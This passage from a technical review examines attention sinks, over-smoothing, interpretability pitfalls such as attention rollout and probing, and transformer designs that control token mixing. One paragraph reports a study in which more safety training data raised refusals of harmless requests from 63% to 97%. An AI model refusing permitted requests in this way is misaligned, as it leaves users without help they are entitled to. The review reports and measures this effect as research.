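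If heads use sinks to switch themselves off, a direct way to do so should make sinks unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output Y by a learned gate before the output matrix:

Y′ = Y ⊙ sigmoid(X W_g)

X holds the normalized token vectors that enter the layer, W_g is a learned matrix, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The sigmoid function returns values between 0 and 1, so each token's gate can reduce what a head adds to that token's residual stream, whichever tokens the head attends to.

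Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants in models with 1.7 billion parameters and models with 15 billion, of which 2.54 billion are active for each token, training them on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. In the 15-billion-parameter model, after 400 billion tokens, the gate reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. It also reduced the average of each layer's largest activation from 1,053 to 94 and perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. Using a similar number of extra parameters for more attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.95.

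The gate removed the sinks because it could close. When Qiu and colleagues restricted it to values between 0.5 and 1, the first token still received 45.1% of the attention. Sun and colleagues found that the gate must also respond to the text. In their seven-billion-parameter models, per-head or per-channel gates computed from the current token's vector cut the share of heads with a sink from 46% to between 4.5% and 6.4%, with almost no change in perplexity. Fixed gates left the share above 40%.

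Gating also helped with long texts, but mostly after a change to the position encoding. Qiu and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter models further on texts of 32K tokens, then used YaRN, a method that adjusts RoPE, to extend their context length to 128K. The table shows the models' scores on RULER.

| Text length | Standard, before YaRN | Gated, before YaRN | Standard, after YaRN | Gated, after YaRN |
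|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 88.9 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 32K | 79.5 | 79.8 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 128K | – | – | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Before YaRN was applied, the two models performed almost equally well at 32K, so sinks did little harm at lengths covered by training. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that changing RoPE disturbs the scores that keep a sink in place, while a gate does not depend on those scores. They have not tested this separately.

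The gated models show that a good language model does not need attention sinks, but it may still need some other limit on mixing. In these models, the gate replaced the sink as that limit. It reduced the average absolute value of the heads' outputs from 0.71 to 0.05, close to the level in the standard model, so attention still added little to the residual stream.

This leaves intact a weaker form of the over-mixing hypothesis, in which deep transformers benefit from heads that can add almost nothing to a token's representation. Attention sinks are one way to achieve this. It is harder to establish whether the benefit comes from keeping tokens distinct, because a closed gate also blocks irrelevant information that would not have made tokens more alike. A direct test would force a trained model's gates open and measure both the similarity of the non-sink tokens and the loss in accuracy.

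Sinks may also do more than switch heads off. The extra softmax term in gpt-oss lets a head attend to nothing, yet Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found sinks on the start token in the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. They suggest that the model uses the start token to add a constant vector, which the extra term cannot do because it has no value vector. In vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues found that gates eliminated sinks with small value vectors but increased the number of sinks that send a shared vector to many tokens.

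## Errors in reading attention maps and activations

A switched-off head can give the first token 98.7% of its attention and still add almost nothing to the residual stream, so reading its attention map as a list of important words is misleading. Researchers also explain model outputs by combining attention maps across layers, decoding the vector at one position, or measuring how vectors are arranged. Each method can give wrong explanations when layers mix tokens, though not always in the way smoothing theory suggests.

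### Multiplying attention maps across layers

An attention map covers one layer. To trace influence through a whole network, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout. In its usual form, it averages the heads in each layer, replaces the resulting matrix A with ½(I + A) to represent the residual connection, and multiplies these matrices across layers:

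R = ½(I + A⁽ᴸ⁾) ⋯ ½(I + A⁽¹⁾)

Row i of R is meant to show how much each input token contributes to the output at position i. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that each entry is the total weight of all paths between two positions.

Suppose the attention weights between two tokens are the same in every layer. Token 1 attends to itself with weight 0.6 and to token 2 with weight 0.4, while token 2 attends to token 1 with weight 0.2 and to itself with weight 0.8. The rows of ½(I + A) are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9), and the product of these matrices across layers changes with depth as follows.

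| Layers | Rollout for position 1 | Rollout for position 2 | Difference in first entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.10, 0.90) | 0.70 |
| 2 | (0.66, 0.34) | (0.17, 0.83) | 0.49 |
| 12 | (0.343, 0.657) | (0.329, 0.671) | 0.014 |
| 24 | (0.3335, 0.6665) | (0.3333, 0.6667) | 0.0002 |

After 24 layers, rollout attributes both outputs to the same mix of one third token 1 and two thirds token 2, though the actual outputs could still be very different. Apart from the factor of ½, rollout is the update X + A X W with W set to the identity. Every eigenvalue h of the value-output weights is then 1, so the tokens converge. With h = −0.5 and the same attention weights, each layer would multiply the gap between the tokens by 0.8 and their shared part by 0.5. The tokens would grow less alike because their shared part would shrink faster than the gap.

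*An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) gives a more extreme example. If two tokens attend only to each other, every entry of ½(I + A) is ½, so rollout loses all dependence on position in a single layer.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this loss with the Dobrushin coefficient κ, which is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows of R. They prove that every row of R lies within 2κ of the average row by the same measure of difference. When κ is small, rollout therefore gives nearly the same result for every output position. The last column of the table gives κ for the two-token example.

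The study trained transformers to predict people's ages from 72 metabolic and clinical variables. As depth rose from 3 to 20 layers, κ fell from 0.17 to 0.0000015, while accuracy barely changed. Uniform attention would give 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.00000095, at 20 layers, so we can infer little from the fall about what these models learned. Training did move the common row further from uniform than it was in untrained models. But the row's ranking of all 72 variables barely correlated with a gradient-based ranking of their effect on the prediction.

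Rola found the same loss in DINOv2-L, a 24-layer vision transformer. Averaged over 512 images, its rollout had a κ of 0.0022. Yet the model supports tasks that need a separate answer for each pixel, such as estimating depth, which it could not do if its vectors had become as similar as the rollout rows. This shows that rollout can lose the distinction between positions in a trained model while the network keeps it.

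### Rollout against interventions

An intervention changes or removes part of the input or computation and measures the effect on the output. Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout matched the effects of blanking out tokens better than raw attention did. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) found the opposite in a broader comparison of transformers. On four of five measures, rollout scored closer to a random ranking than raw attention did.

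Newer tests also give mixed results. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, studied transformers that read a cell's genes as tokens and classify the cell. They perturbed genes in order of estimated relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least. Each order produces a curve of the model's output, and a good ranking makes the two curves differ widely. The table gives the area between them.

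| Method | Pythia-410M, decoder | Gemma2-2B, decoder | scGPT, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |
| Best relevance-propagation rule | 1.283 | 1.085 | 5.140 |

Relevance propagation traces a particular prediction back through all parts of the network, including the MLPs. Rollout was useless in the two decoders, which have causal masks, but carried some information in the encoder. The mask may explain this difference, since it pushes rollout towards the first token as depth increases, but the models also differ in other ways.

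*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) compared token rankings with the effects of activation patching, which replaces an internal vector with one from another run. Over 2,000 examples, rollout's rank correlation with the patching effects was 0.49 in GPT-J 6B and 0.47 in Llama-3.1 70B. About 30% of rollout's ten highest-ranked tokens had almost no effect. HETA's correlations were 0.78 and 0.75, but part of its score measures the effect of masking a token, which gives it an advantage in this comparison.

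Rollout also gives the same map whichever class the model scores highest. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) acknowledges this but argues that rollout closely reflects how a vision transformer routes information. Attention weights can still be useful if researchers calibrate them against interventions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that attention-based attribution was accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others. Its method instead learns to use attention weights to predict the effect of removing tokens, accounting for the different roles of heads.

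A quick check is to compare the rollout rows for several output positions. If the rows are nearly equal, rollout cannot explain why the outputs differ. If the rows differ, removing or patching the highest-ranked tokens shows whether the ranking is right.

### Information stored at another position

Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from an internal vector, or look for features, which are directions in the vector space that seem to have a meaning. What they find at a position may have come from other tokens through attention, so it is a mistake to assume that it describes the token there. Brunner and colleagues found that in BERT's last layer, a token's own input typically accounted for only about a tenth of the total influence on its vector.

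For example, in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a vision-language model had to list the panels of an image that contained a requested shape. The comma itself carries no information about the image, but a probe on the vector at the last comma predicted whether a given panel had that shape with 95.9% accuracy at layer 17 and 99.3% at layer 21, compared with 67% by chance.

Ordinary text gives similar results. According to *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), earlier studies found that the vector at a full stop summarizes the preceding sentence, and that models gather information about a person or place at the last token of its name. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) trained probes to identify the previous token from the vector at the current position. In a standard 12-layer transformer, the probe's loss rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to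 3.98 at layer 12, which means the typical probability it gave the correct token fell from about 12% to about 2%. The vector thus contained information about the previous token for most of the network and largely lost it in the last two layers, as it came to represent the prediction of the next token.

Where information is easiest to read can also change with depth. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that in early and middle layers, probes generally identified a cell's type better from the average of all token vectors than from a single vector. Near the output, information about the type was increasingly concentrated in one summary token.

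These examples show selective copying, whereas indiscriminate smoothing would leave a little of every token at every position. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) tested whether the words surrounding an entity's name store that name. When the researchers stopped the output position from attending to the name itself, the model generally could not retrieve the name from the surrounding words, except when they stated correct facts closely associated with the entity. A token can therefore influence how a model uses a name without holding a copy of it.

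Researchers can check where a probe's information comes from by keeping the token fixed and changing the text or image elsewhere. If the probe's output changes, the information came from another position. They can then patch the vector into a different run to see whether the model uses that information. Probing studies show that vectors hold information from other positions, but no one knows how many published descriptions of features are wrong because they overlook this.

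A similar mistake is to assume that a feature found in one layer's output lasts through later layers. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the additions of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two additions are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. The additions of layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. The effect was absent early in training, and interventions showed that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's addition. A feature may therefore be partly gone after the next layer, so a researcher should also look for it in later layers.

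### What centering changes

Centering subtracts the average vector from every token's vector. This removes a component that all tokens share, but it works poorly when one vector is much longer than the others.

Two examples each start with 1,000 tokens whose vectors are mutually perpendicular and have length 1. In one, every token also has the same extra component of length 3 in a new direction. In the other, the tokens have no shared component, but an additional first token has a perpendicular vector of length 1,000. Vectors that long occur in the middle layers of some language models.

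| Treatment | Cosine similarity between ordinary tokens | Share of squared length along the strongest direction |
|---|---|---|
| Shared component, uncentered | 0.90 | 90% |
| Shared component, centered | −0.001 | 0.1% |
| Long first token, uncentered | 0 | 99.9% |
| Long first token, centered | 0.50 | 99.9% |
| Long first token, removed | 0 | 0.1% |

In the first case, centering shows that the tokens are almost entirely different. In the second, it makes unrelated tokens look similar. The long vector shifts the average about one unit in its own direction, so subtracting the average gives every ordinary token the same new component of that length. Even after centering, the strongest direction describes almost only the first token.

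Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which centered vectors vary most, so a very long vector can dominate the result even after centering. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of features and rebuild each vector from a few of them, can have the same problem if they minimize squared error on unscaled vectors. In this example, a 0.1% error in the long vector adds as much squared error as failing to reconstruct an ordinary token at all.

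Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues showed that one long vector distorts spectral measures and accounts for most of the apparent compression in the middle layers. The effect on learned features is only inferred from the arithmetic here, and it depends on whether researchers rescale the vectors or leave out the first token.

Even a centered analysis can be hard to interpret. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) pooled the last-token vectors from all layers, centered them, applied PCA and compared the third principal component across models trained with different shares of safety data. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the component's alignment with the reference model's fell from 1.0 to 0.75, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 63% to 97%. A training penalty against concentrated variance reduced these refusals, which supports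 a link between refusals and the geometry of the representations. But when several components have similar variance, a small change in the data can rotate or reorder them, so weaker alignment need not mean that the model's representations were disrupted.

Researchers can check for these distortions by repeating a measurement with the first token removed, then with the remaining vectors centered. Centering can remove information contained in the average, such as a text's language or subject. Subtracting the average over a large collection of texts, instead of the average within each text, keeps more of that information.

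### Sinks mistaken for important tokens

Attention maps leave out value vectors, which are often small at attention sinks. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) reports that Kobayashi and colleagues found that models can give high attention to tokens with small value vectors, particularly frequent and uninformative words.

Rollout carries this error through the whole network. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) plotted rollout maps for six language models, including BERT, Gemma2-2B and Llama3.2-3B. Most of the weight went to a few unimportant tokens, and the maps for different sentences were hard to tell apart. These plots clearly show that treating weight as importance can lead a reader to mistake a sink for important content.

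Removing a whole sink token is a poor test of whether its content matters. Removing the start marker badly damaged the small model that Barbero and colleagues had trained with it. The marker carried no information about the text, but without it the heads lost their usual way of switching off. A better test keeps the attention weights and removes only the content. Value Zeroing, introduced in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), sets a token's value vector to zero in one layer and measures how the layer's outputs change. The measured change includes the effects of the residual connection and the MLP. In the paper's tests, the method was more faithful to the models' decisions than the alternatives.

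Removing whole heads addresses a different question, whether those heads matter. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes removal as the strongest way to establish this, but warns that it may produce internal vectors unlike those the network normally processes and that one head can have several functions.

Vision transformers can produce a related artifact. According to Rola, Darcet and colleagues found that these models use a few image patches to store information about the whole image, and that the vectors at those patches become unusually long. A bright spot in an attention map may therefore mark a storage patch rather than an important part of the picture. A probe at that patch could also reflect the entire image, and the patch's long vector could dominate a PCA.

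Darcet and colleagues added register tokens, extra learned vectors that correspond to no patch, so that the model could store this information outside the image patches. The model still needs somewhere to store it. That need helps explain the artifact, and it fits the later finding by Fesser and colleagues that some sinks in vision transformers send a shared vector to many tokens.

Registers also differ from one another. Rola found that in about half of the layers of three DINOv2 models, a single register or the classification token had an outsized effect on κ, and it was usually the same register. Averaging the registers could hide this difference.

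### Spectral signatures of valid proofs

Some researchers use measures of the attention graph to judge whether a model's output is correct. In *Geometry of Reason*, Noël (2026) gave proofs to seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each layer, he averaged the attention matrices of all heads, made the result symmetric and computed its Laplacian. He then used the Laplacian to split the token vectors into low and high frequencies, and his main measure is the share of the vectors' squared length in the upper half of the frequencies.

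Valid proofs had smoother vectors (a lower high-frequency share) than invalid ones. We would expect the opposite if smoothing mainly destroyed useful information.

The data included 154 valid proofs written by people and 300 invalid ones generated by models, drawn from MiniF2F, a set of formal competition problems. Noël classified 85.9% to 95.6% of proofs correctly using a single measure and one threshold, with settings chosen on the full data. With nested cross-validation, which chooses the measure, layer and threshold on separate data, accuracy was 82.8% to 85.9%. Always answering "invalid" gives about 57%.

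These figures depend on changed labels. Noël reviewed proofs that his method had classified as valid but the proof checker had rejected, and relabelled 33 to 51 of them per model as valid. Each change turned an error of the method into a success. Together, the changes add 7 to 11 percentage points when the settings stay the same. An audit of 51 relabelled proofs found that 65% had failed only for technical reasons, but 14% were incomplete proofs in which the model's output included a statement that it had failed. An independent review of all the labels, including those for proofs on which the method and the checker gave the same result, would be a fairer basis.

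The method may also partly distinguish human from model writing. Noël compared 16 relabelled model proofs with 16 faulty ones. One measure separated the two groups, but the differences on the others were not statistically significant. In a stronger control, introducing errors into 40 human proofs raised the average high-frequency share from 0.331 to 0.378 in Llama-3.2-1B. This supports a link with errors, although deleting steps or inserting the wrong lemma also changes the text in other ways.

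Noël also used the measure to choose among 16 proofs that Llama-3.1-8B generated for each problem. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random valid proof above a random invalid one.

| Method | Correct first choice | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.4% | – |
| Model's log-probability | 29.8% | 0.979 |
| Uncertainty about each token | 30.4% | 0.971 |
| High-frequency share | 34.2% | 0.962 |
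| Log-probability and high-frequency share | 37.1% | 0.988 |

The graph measure made better first choices than log-probability but had a lower AUC. Combining the two gave the best results on both metrics, so the graph measure seems to add information. The signal was much weaker on ordinary written mathematics, where accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 76.6% for always giving the more common answer. On a balanced sample, where chance is 50%, accuracy was 68.4%.

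The interpretation of the measure is less certain. It counts the constant signal among the low frequencies, so a larger component shared by all tokens lowers the high-frequency share even if the differences between tokens stay the same. In layers where the first token has a very long vector, the result depends almost entirely on that token's connections. These possible distortions are inferences from the formula. Another of Noël's measures, smoothness, cannot be negative as he defines it, but he reports negative values for invalid proofs, so he must have computed a different quantity.

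### Context sharing and hallucination

In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (September 2026), Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues looked for signs of over-squashing in attention graphs when models gave false or unsupported answers. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 3,610 Google search questions from NQ-Open. GPT-4 labelled the answers, and its labels matched human judgments on 87% to 92% of 100 sampled prompts.

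Jalilifard and colleagues took the entropy of attention and three percentiles of a score called mutual outgoingness from each head, then trained a linear classifier on these features. The classifier's AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.85 across 16 combinations of model, dataset and sampling temperature, and it exceeded both baselines in 13 of them. One baseline used eigenvalues of attention graphs, and the other, EigenScore, compared several generated answers. The average advantage over the better baseline was only 1.3 percentage points. The researchers also ran EigenScore without the prompt variations in its original design, which may have weakened it.

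The interpretation as impaired context sharing is less well supported than the accuracy. Outgoingness adds up the attention that each of two tokens gives to tokens other than itself. Each token's attention weights sum to one, so outgoingness equals 2 minus the two tokens' weights on themselves. It therefore counts attention to a sink as context sharing, even if the sink passes on almost no content. The direction of the effect also varied by model. Hallucinated answers had more diffuse attention in Llama and Mistral, but more self-attention in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B. Jalilifard and colleagues describe both patterns as impaired sharing.

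The study acknowledges that its measures cannot separate blocked information from ordinary sinks or from a model's lack of knowledge. It therefore demonstrates a correlation between hallucination and attention patterns for short English answers, but only infers the link to over-squashing. A direct test would be to restore the supposedly blocked information by patching and check whether the answer becomes correct. The study also did not compare its classifier with the log-probability the model assigns to its answer, a simple baseline that had a higher AUC than the graph measure in Noël's proof search.

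## Architectures designed to control smoothing

To test more directly whether smoothing causes errors, researchers can change how a model mixes tokens, train it and measure its accuracy. Most of these designs aim to keep tokens distinct. Laplacian heads, a design from February 2026, instead make tokens more alike, and they also improve accuracy.

### Replacing the attention matrix

With a residual connection, one layer multiplies a pattern of token vectors by 1 + ha, where a is an eigenvalue of the attention matrix A and h is an eigenvalue of the value-output weights W. Several designs change a by replacing A with another matrix. In the table below, I is the identity matrix and U is the uniform matrix, whose entries are all 1/n for n tokens. Multiplying by U replaces each token's vector with the average over all tokens.

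| Design | Matrix used instead of A | Eigenvalue for the shared signal | Eigenvalue for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | A | 1 | a |
| AttnScale | U + (1 + ω)(A − U) | 1 | (1 + ω)a |
| Centered attention | A − U | 0 | a |
| Graph-filter attention | w₀I + c₁A + c₂A² | w₀ + c₁ + c₂ | w₀ + c₁a + c₂a² |
| Laplacian head | I − A | 0 | 1 − a |

The effect still depends on the sign of h. With a = 0.8 and h = 0.5, standard attention multiplies the shared part by 1.5 and the difference by 1.4, so the tokens grow slightly more alike. Centered attention leaves the shared part unchanged and multiplies the difference by 1.4, so they grow less alike. With h = −0.5, the factors are 0.5 and 0.6 for standard attention, which now makes the tokens less alike, and 1 and 0.6 for centered attention, which now makes them more alike. Training can therefore produce weights that undo a design's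 intended effect.

### Rescaling and centering

AttnScale, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022 for vision transformers, learns one number ω for each head. Training starts at ω = 0, which gives ordinary attention. If two tokens each have an attention weight of 0.75 on themselves and 0.25 on the other, ω = 1 changes the weights to 1 and 0, so the tokens no longer mix. With ω = 2, the weights are 1.25 and −0.25, and the head enlarges the difference between the tokens. A second method, FeatScale, splits the attention output into the average token and the remainder and learns how strongly to weight each, without changing the attention matrix. The two methods raised ImageNet accuracy by up to 1.1 percentage points in DeiT, 0.6 in CaiT and 0.5 in Swin, three families of vision transformers.

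AttnScale also sharpens attention. With 100 tokens and ω = 1, it raises an attention weight of 0.4 to 0.79 and makes any weight below 0.005 negative. This sharpening could improve accuracy even if smoothing had done no harm.

*Centered Self-Attention Layers* (Ali, Galanti and Wolf, 2023) subtracts U from the attention matrix so that each row of weights sums to zero. Nait Saada and colleagues later proposed the same subtraction. It has to come after the softmax, because softmax cancels a constant added to every score. In this form, it suits only models without a causal mask, since U gives weight to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

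In simulations, Ali and colleagues passed 100 perpendicular tokens through untrained transformers with up to 2,000 layers, adding γU to each attention matrix. The rank fell to one for every γ above −1, but not for −1 or below. In the version with identity weights, the growth factors explain this threshold. The shared signal has eigenvalue 1 + γ, and a is close to 0 for every difference because attention is almost uniform, so the shared part outgrows the differences as soon as 1 + γ is positive. In the other version, they drew all weights between 0 and 1. Such weights push every vector in a common direction, which probably exaggerates the collapse compared with a normally initialized network.

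The paper's best evidence for centering comes from a task in which a network learns to outline objects from labels that only name them. The network locates each object using a map computed from the last layer's patch vectors, and the map is useless if those vectors are all the same. Centering raised the maps' score from 28.1 to 56.1 mIoU, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions on a scale from 0 to 100. In the full training pipeline, it raised the final segmentation score from 68.9 to 71.8. The runs with and without centering used the same pipeline, and centering adds no parameters, so a larger model cannot explain the gain. A plausible cause is that centering preserves differences between patches, although maps from an intermediate layer got worse in the full pipeline, falling from 66.3 to 63.5.

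Centering also helped deep graph convolutional networks. On Cora, with each method tuned separately, it raised the accuracy of a 32-layer network from 20% to 71%. But a two-layer network with centering reached 82%, so the extra depth still lowered accuracy.

### Higher powers of the attention matrix

Choi, Wi and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!*, treated attention as a graph filter and gave it two more terms:

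w₀I + w₁A + w_K Aᴷ

The identity passes on each token's own value vector, and Aᴷ represents K rounds of averaging. With suitable learned coefficients, the filter can either smooth tokens or enlarge their differences. Computing Aᴷ takes a lot of computation, so the method replaces it with A + (K − 1)(A² − A), which is why the table above lists only A and A².

The replacement is exact for K = 2 but can be poor for larger K. With a = 0.5 and K = 5, the true eigenvalue is 0.03 and the approximate one is −0.5. Choi and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2K√n, but Aᴷ itself is at most √n by the same measure, so the bound does not show that the approximation is close. The trained filter may still be useful, but it is better described as a learned quadratic than as many rounds of averaging.

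One study compared several designs on ImageNet using DeiT-S, which has 22 million parameters at 12 layers and about twice as many at 24. ContraNorm is a normalization method that pushes token vectors apart.

| Method | Accuracy, 12 layers | Accuracy, 24 layers | Gain, 12 layers | Gain, 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DeiT-S | 79.8% | 80.5% | – | – |
| ContraNorm | 80.4% | 80.7% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
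| AttnScale | 80.7% | 81.1% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| FeatScale | 80.9% | 81.3% | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Graph filter | 81.1% | 81.5% | 1.3 | 1.0 |

All four methods helped the deeper model less than the shallower one, the opposite of what we would expect if they worked mainly by preventing smoothing from building up over many layers. Gains often shrink as accuracy rises, so this result does not rule out that explanation, but it is a reason to consider others. Extra parameters are unlikely to explain the gains, since the graph filter adds at most a few hundred.

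The graph filter raised BERT's average GLUE score from 82.5 to 83.6. Choi and colleagues chose the best filter settings for each GLUE task and kept the other settings fixed, so some of this gain may come from trying several versions. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on three text collections, the filter lowered average perplexity only from 18.81 to 18.76. In speech recognition, it reduced the word error rate from 11.0% to 10.3% with 100 hours of training audio, and from 2.42% to 2.31% with 960 hours. The filter also lowered token similarity in DeiT-S, but a more flexible layer could produce both lower similarity and higher accuracy.

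### Pulling tokens back

Nguyen, Nguyen and Baraniuk (2023), in *Mitigating Over-smoothing in Transformers via Regularized Nonlocal Functionals*, start from image denoising. They show that when queries equal keys, the attention average is one step of gradient descent on a sum of squared differences between tokens, weighted by similarity. This sum is a form of Dirichlet energy. A denoising method would also penalize moving too far from the original image, so they add such a penalty. The resulting design, NeuTRENO, computes

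Y = A V + λ(V⁽¹⁾ − V)

where V holds the current layer's value vectors, V⁽¹⁾ holds the first layer's, and λ is a constant. They prove that tokens do not all converge to one vector under the corresponding continuous process.

Unlike this derivation, the practical version uses separate queries and keys and gives each layer its own value matrix. Because the value matrices differ, V⁽¹⁾ − V reflects a change of coordinates as well as how far a token has moved. The added term also gives every layer direct access to the first layer's values, which may make training easier.

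| Task | Standard model | NeuTRENO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, DeiT | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| ADE20K segmentation, mIoU | 35.7 | 37.2 |
| WikiText-103 test perplexity (lower is better) | 34.3 | 33.7 |

In the standard DeiT models, the cosine similarity between tokens was about 0.9 in the last two layers. NeuTRENO made it much lower. It also clearly improved segmentation, which is consistent with the idea that excess smoothing had been harmful, because segmentation needs a separate prediction for each part of an image.

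FeatScale raised accuracy by only 0.2 points in the same ImageNet experiment, compared with 1.1 points on DeiT-S, so its benefit depends heavily on the model. Adding NeuTRENO to a trained DeiT and fine-tuning the model for a third as many epochs gave 72.6% accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues compared this result with the original model, not with one given the same extra training, so that training could account for part of the gain.

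### Subtracting a second attention map

The Differential Transformer computes two softmax attention maps per head, A₁ and A₂, and uses A₁ − λA₂ as the attention weights, where λ is learned. Its stated purpose is to cancel attention noise, the weight that both maps place on irrelevant tokens.

The same subtraction also changes the eigenvalue for the shared signal. Each map returns this signal unchanged, so their weighted difference multiplies it by 1 − λ. With λ = 0.8, the eigenvalue falls from 1 to 0.2. With λ = 1, the dominant eigenvector of ordinary attention disappears from the head's output, as it does in centered attention. This follows from the algebra, which does not show that removing the signal is why the design works.

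Replacing A₂ with the uniform matrix would test the spectral explanation. This would reduce the shared signal by the same amount, but it could not cancel noise that depends on the text. If the model did equally well, reducing the shared signal would probably explain the gain. Accuracy comparisons with other architectures cannot separate this explanation from noise cancellation.

### Carrying attention scores between layers

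In November 2025, *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* introduced a design based on Hopfield networks, an older model of associative memory. Each layer averages its own attention scores with a running total H from earlier layers:

H⁽ˡ⁾ = α′ H⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + (1 − α′) Q Kᵀ

X⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = α X⁽ˡ⁾ + (1 − α) softmax(H⁽ˡ⁾) V

The rows of Q and K are the tokens' queries and keys. Scores from earlier layers, where tokens were still distinct, still influence attention in later layers. This weakens the feedback in which similar tokens produce similar attention rows.

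The design adds no trainable parameters. With α = α′ = 0.5, it lowered GPT-2 Small's perplexity on WikiText-103 from 22.9 to 20.7 and GPT-2 Medium's from 20.9 to 19.6. Perplexity fell much less with the more modern LLaMA architecture, from 14.5 to 14.3. In an 86-million-parameter vision transformer, ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.1% to 77.1% with α = α′ = 0.7. Many pairs of tokens in the standard GPT-2 Medium had a cosine similarity of almost 1. With the new design, the peak near 1 in the distribution of cosine similarities disappeared.

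An ablation varied α and α′ separately in a 5.5-million-parameter vision transformer on CIFAR-100. With α fixed at 0.5, turning off the carried scores reduced accuracy from 72.1% to 71.2%. This drop is smaller than the difference between two neighbouring settings, α′ = 0.2 (72.3%) and α′ = 0.3 (70.8%). The standard model of this size reached 73.1%, better than every setting tested. The ablation therefore cannot explain the gains in larger models, and the paper concludes only that less rank collapse "may have contributed".

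### Smoothing on purpose

A mechanism called consensus replaces attention with an explicit low-pass filter. Venkatasubramanian, Moushegian and colleagues (2026) studied it in January 2026. Consensus first maps each token to a vector uᵢ, then takes one gradient step that lowers the energy

E(u) = ½ Σ (uᵢ − uⱼ)ᵀ Rᵢⱼ (uᵢ − uⱼ)

The sum covers pairs of nearby tokens. A small network computes each matrix Rᵢⱼ from the two tokens, so the strength of smoothing depends on the text and can differ between directions.

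The main benefit was tolerance of high learning rates. The table shows validation loss for text models with 385 million parameters. The hybrid uses attention in the first half of its layers and consensus in the rest.

| Learning rate | Attention | Consensus | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 3.77 | 4.48 | 3.77 |
| 0.0005 | 7.18 | 4.43 | 6.46 |
| 0.001 | 7.20 | 4.50 | – |

Consensus remained stable where attention failed, but its best loss was much higher than attention's. The hybrid matched attention at the best learning rate, but it also did badly at twice that rate.

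Venkatasubramanian and colleagues also tested attention limited to nearby tokens to check whether locality alone explains the stability. In text models with 54 million parameters, they used the curvature of the loss to estimate which training steps were stable. At a learning rate of 0.001, all steps were stable with local attention and with consensus, and none with full attention. At 0.005, 67% were stable with consensus, and none with local or full attention. Locality therefore explains part of consensus's advantage. The rest may not come from smoothing, because consensus also lacks the query-key product, which earlier research had linked to instability at high learning rates.

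### A side-path for long texts

Tao and colleagues presented a different remedy in July 2026. They argue that a mixing matrix should move information quickly between distant tokens without reducing everything to a few directions. They scale its singular values so that the largest is 1, write the spectral gap as γ = 1 − σ₂, and obtain

R = 1 + (1 − γ)² + σ₃² + σ₄² + …

They call R the effective rank, but it is the stable rank defined earlier. A large gap keeps R low because no later singular value can exceed σ₂. For 1,000 tokens and a gap of 0.9, R is at most about 11.

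Their design leaves attention unchanged and adds a second path beside it:

X′ = X + Attention(X) + g T(X)

T applies a moving average twice, with a window that doubles in each layer. In the second layer, it combines the current token and the two before it with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. In the eleventh, it reaches back 2,046 tokens. A network with about 50 parameters computes the factor g from only the layer and the length of the text.

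On NoLiMa, which tests whether models can find facts that share few words with the question, the model kept 83% accuracy at eight times its training length. This was about 30 percentage points above the Differential Transformer and 50 above gated attention. Extra parameters could not plausibly explain such a gap.

Reduced smoothing does not obviously explain the gain on long texts either, because T is itself an average. It multiplies the part that tokens share by 1 + g and, over repeated layers, amplifies the differences between them by no more than that. The side-path may help mainly by reliably carrying information from distant tokens, whatever attention does. When an ablation replaced the adaptive g with a fixed number, accuracy on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, fell to 21%, which is below chance. The strength of the side-path clearly matters, but the ablation does not test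 whether a higher rank caused the gain on long texts.

### Laplacian heads

Zhang and Papyan replaced A with I − A in some or all heads, leaving everything else unchanged:

X′ = X + Σ A N W + Σ (I − A) N W

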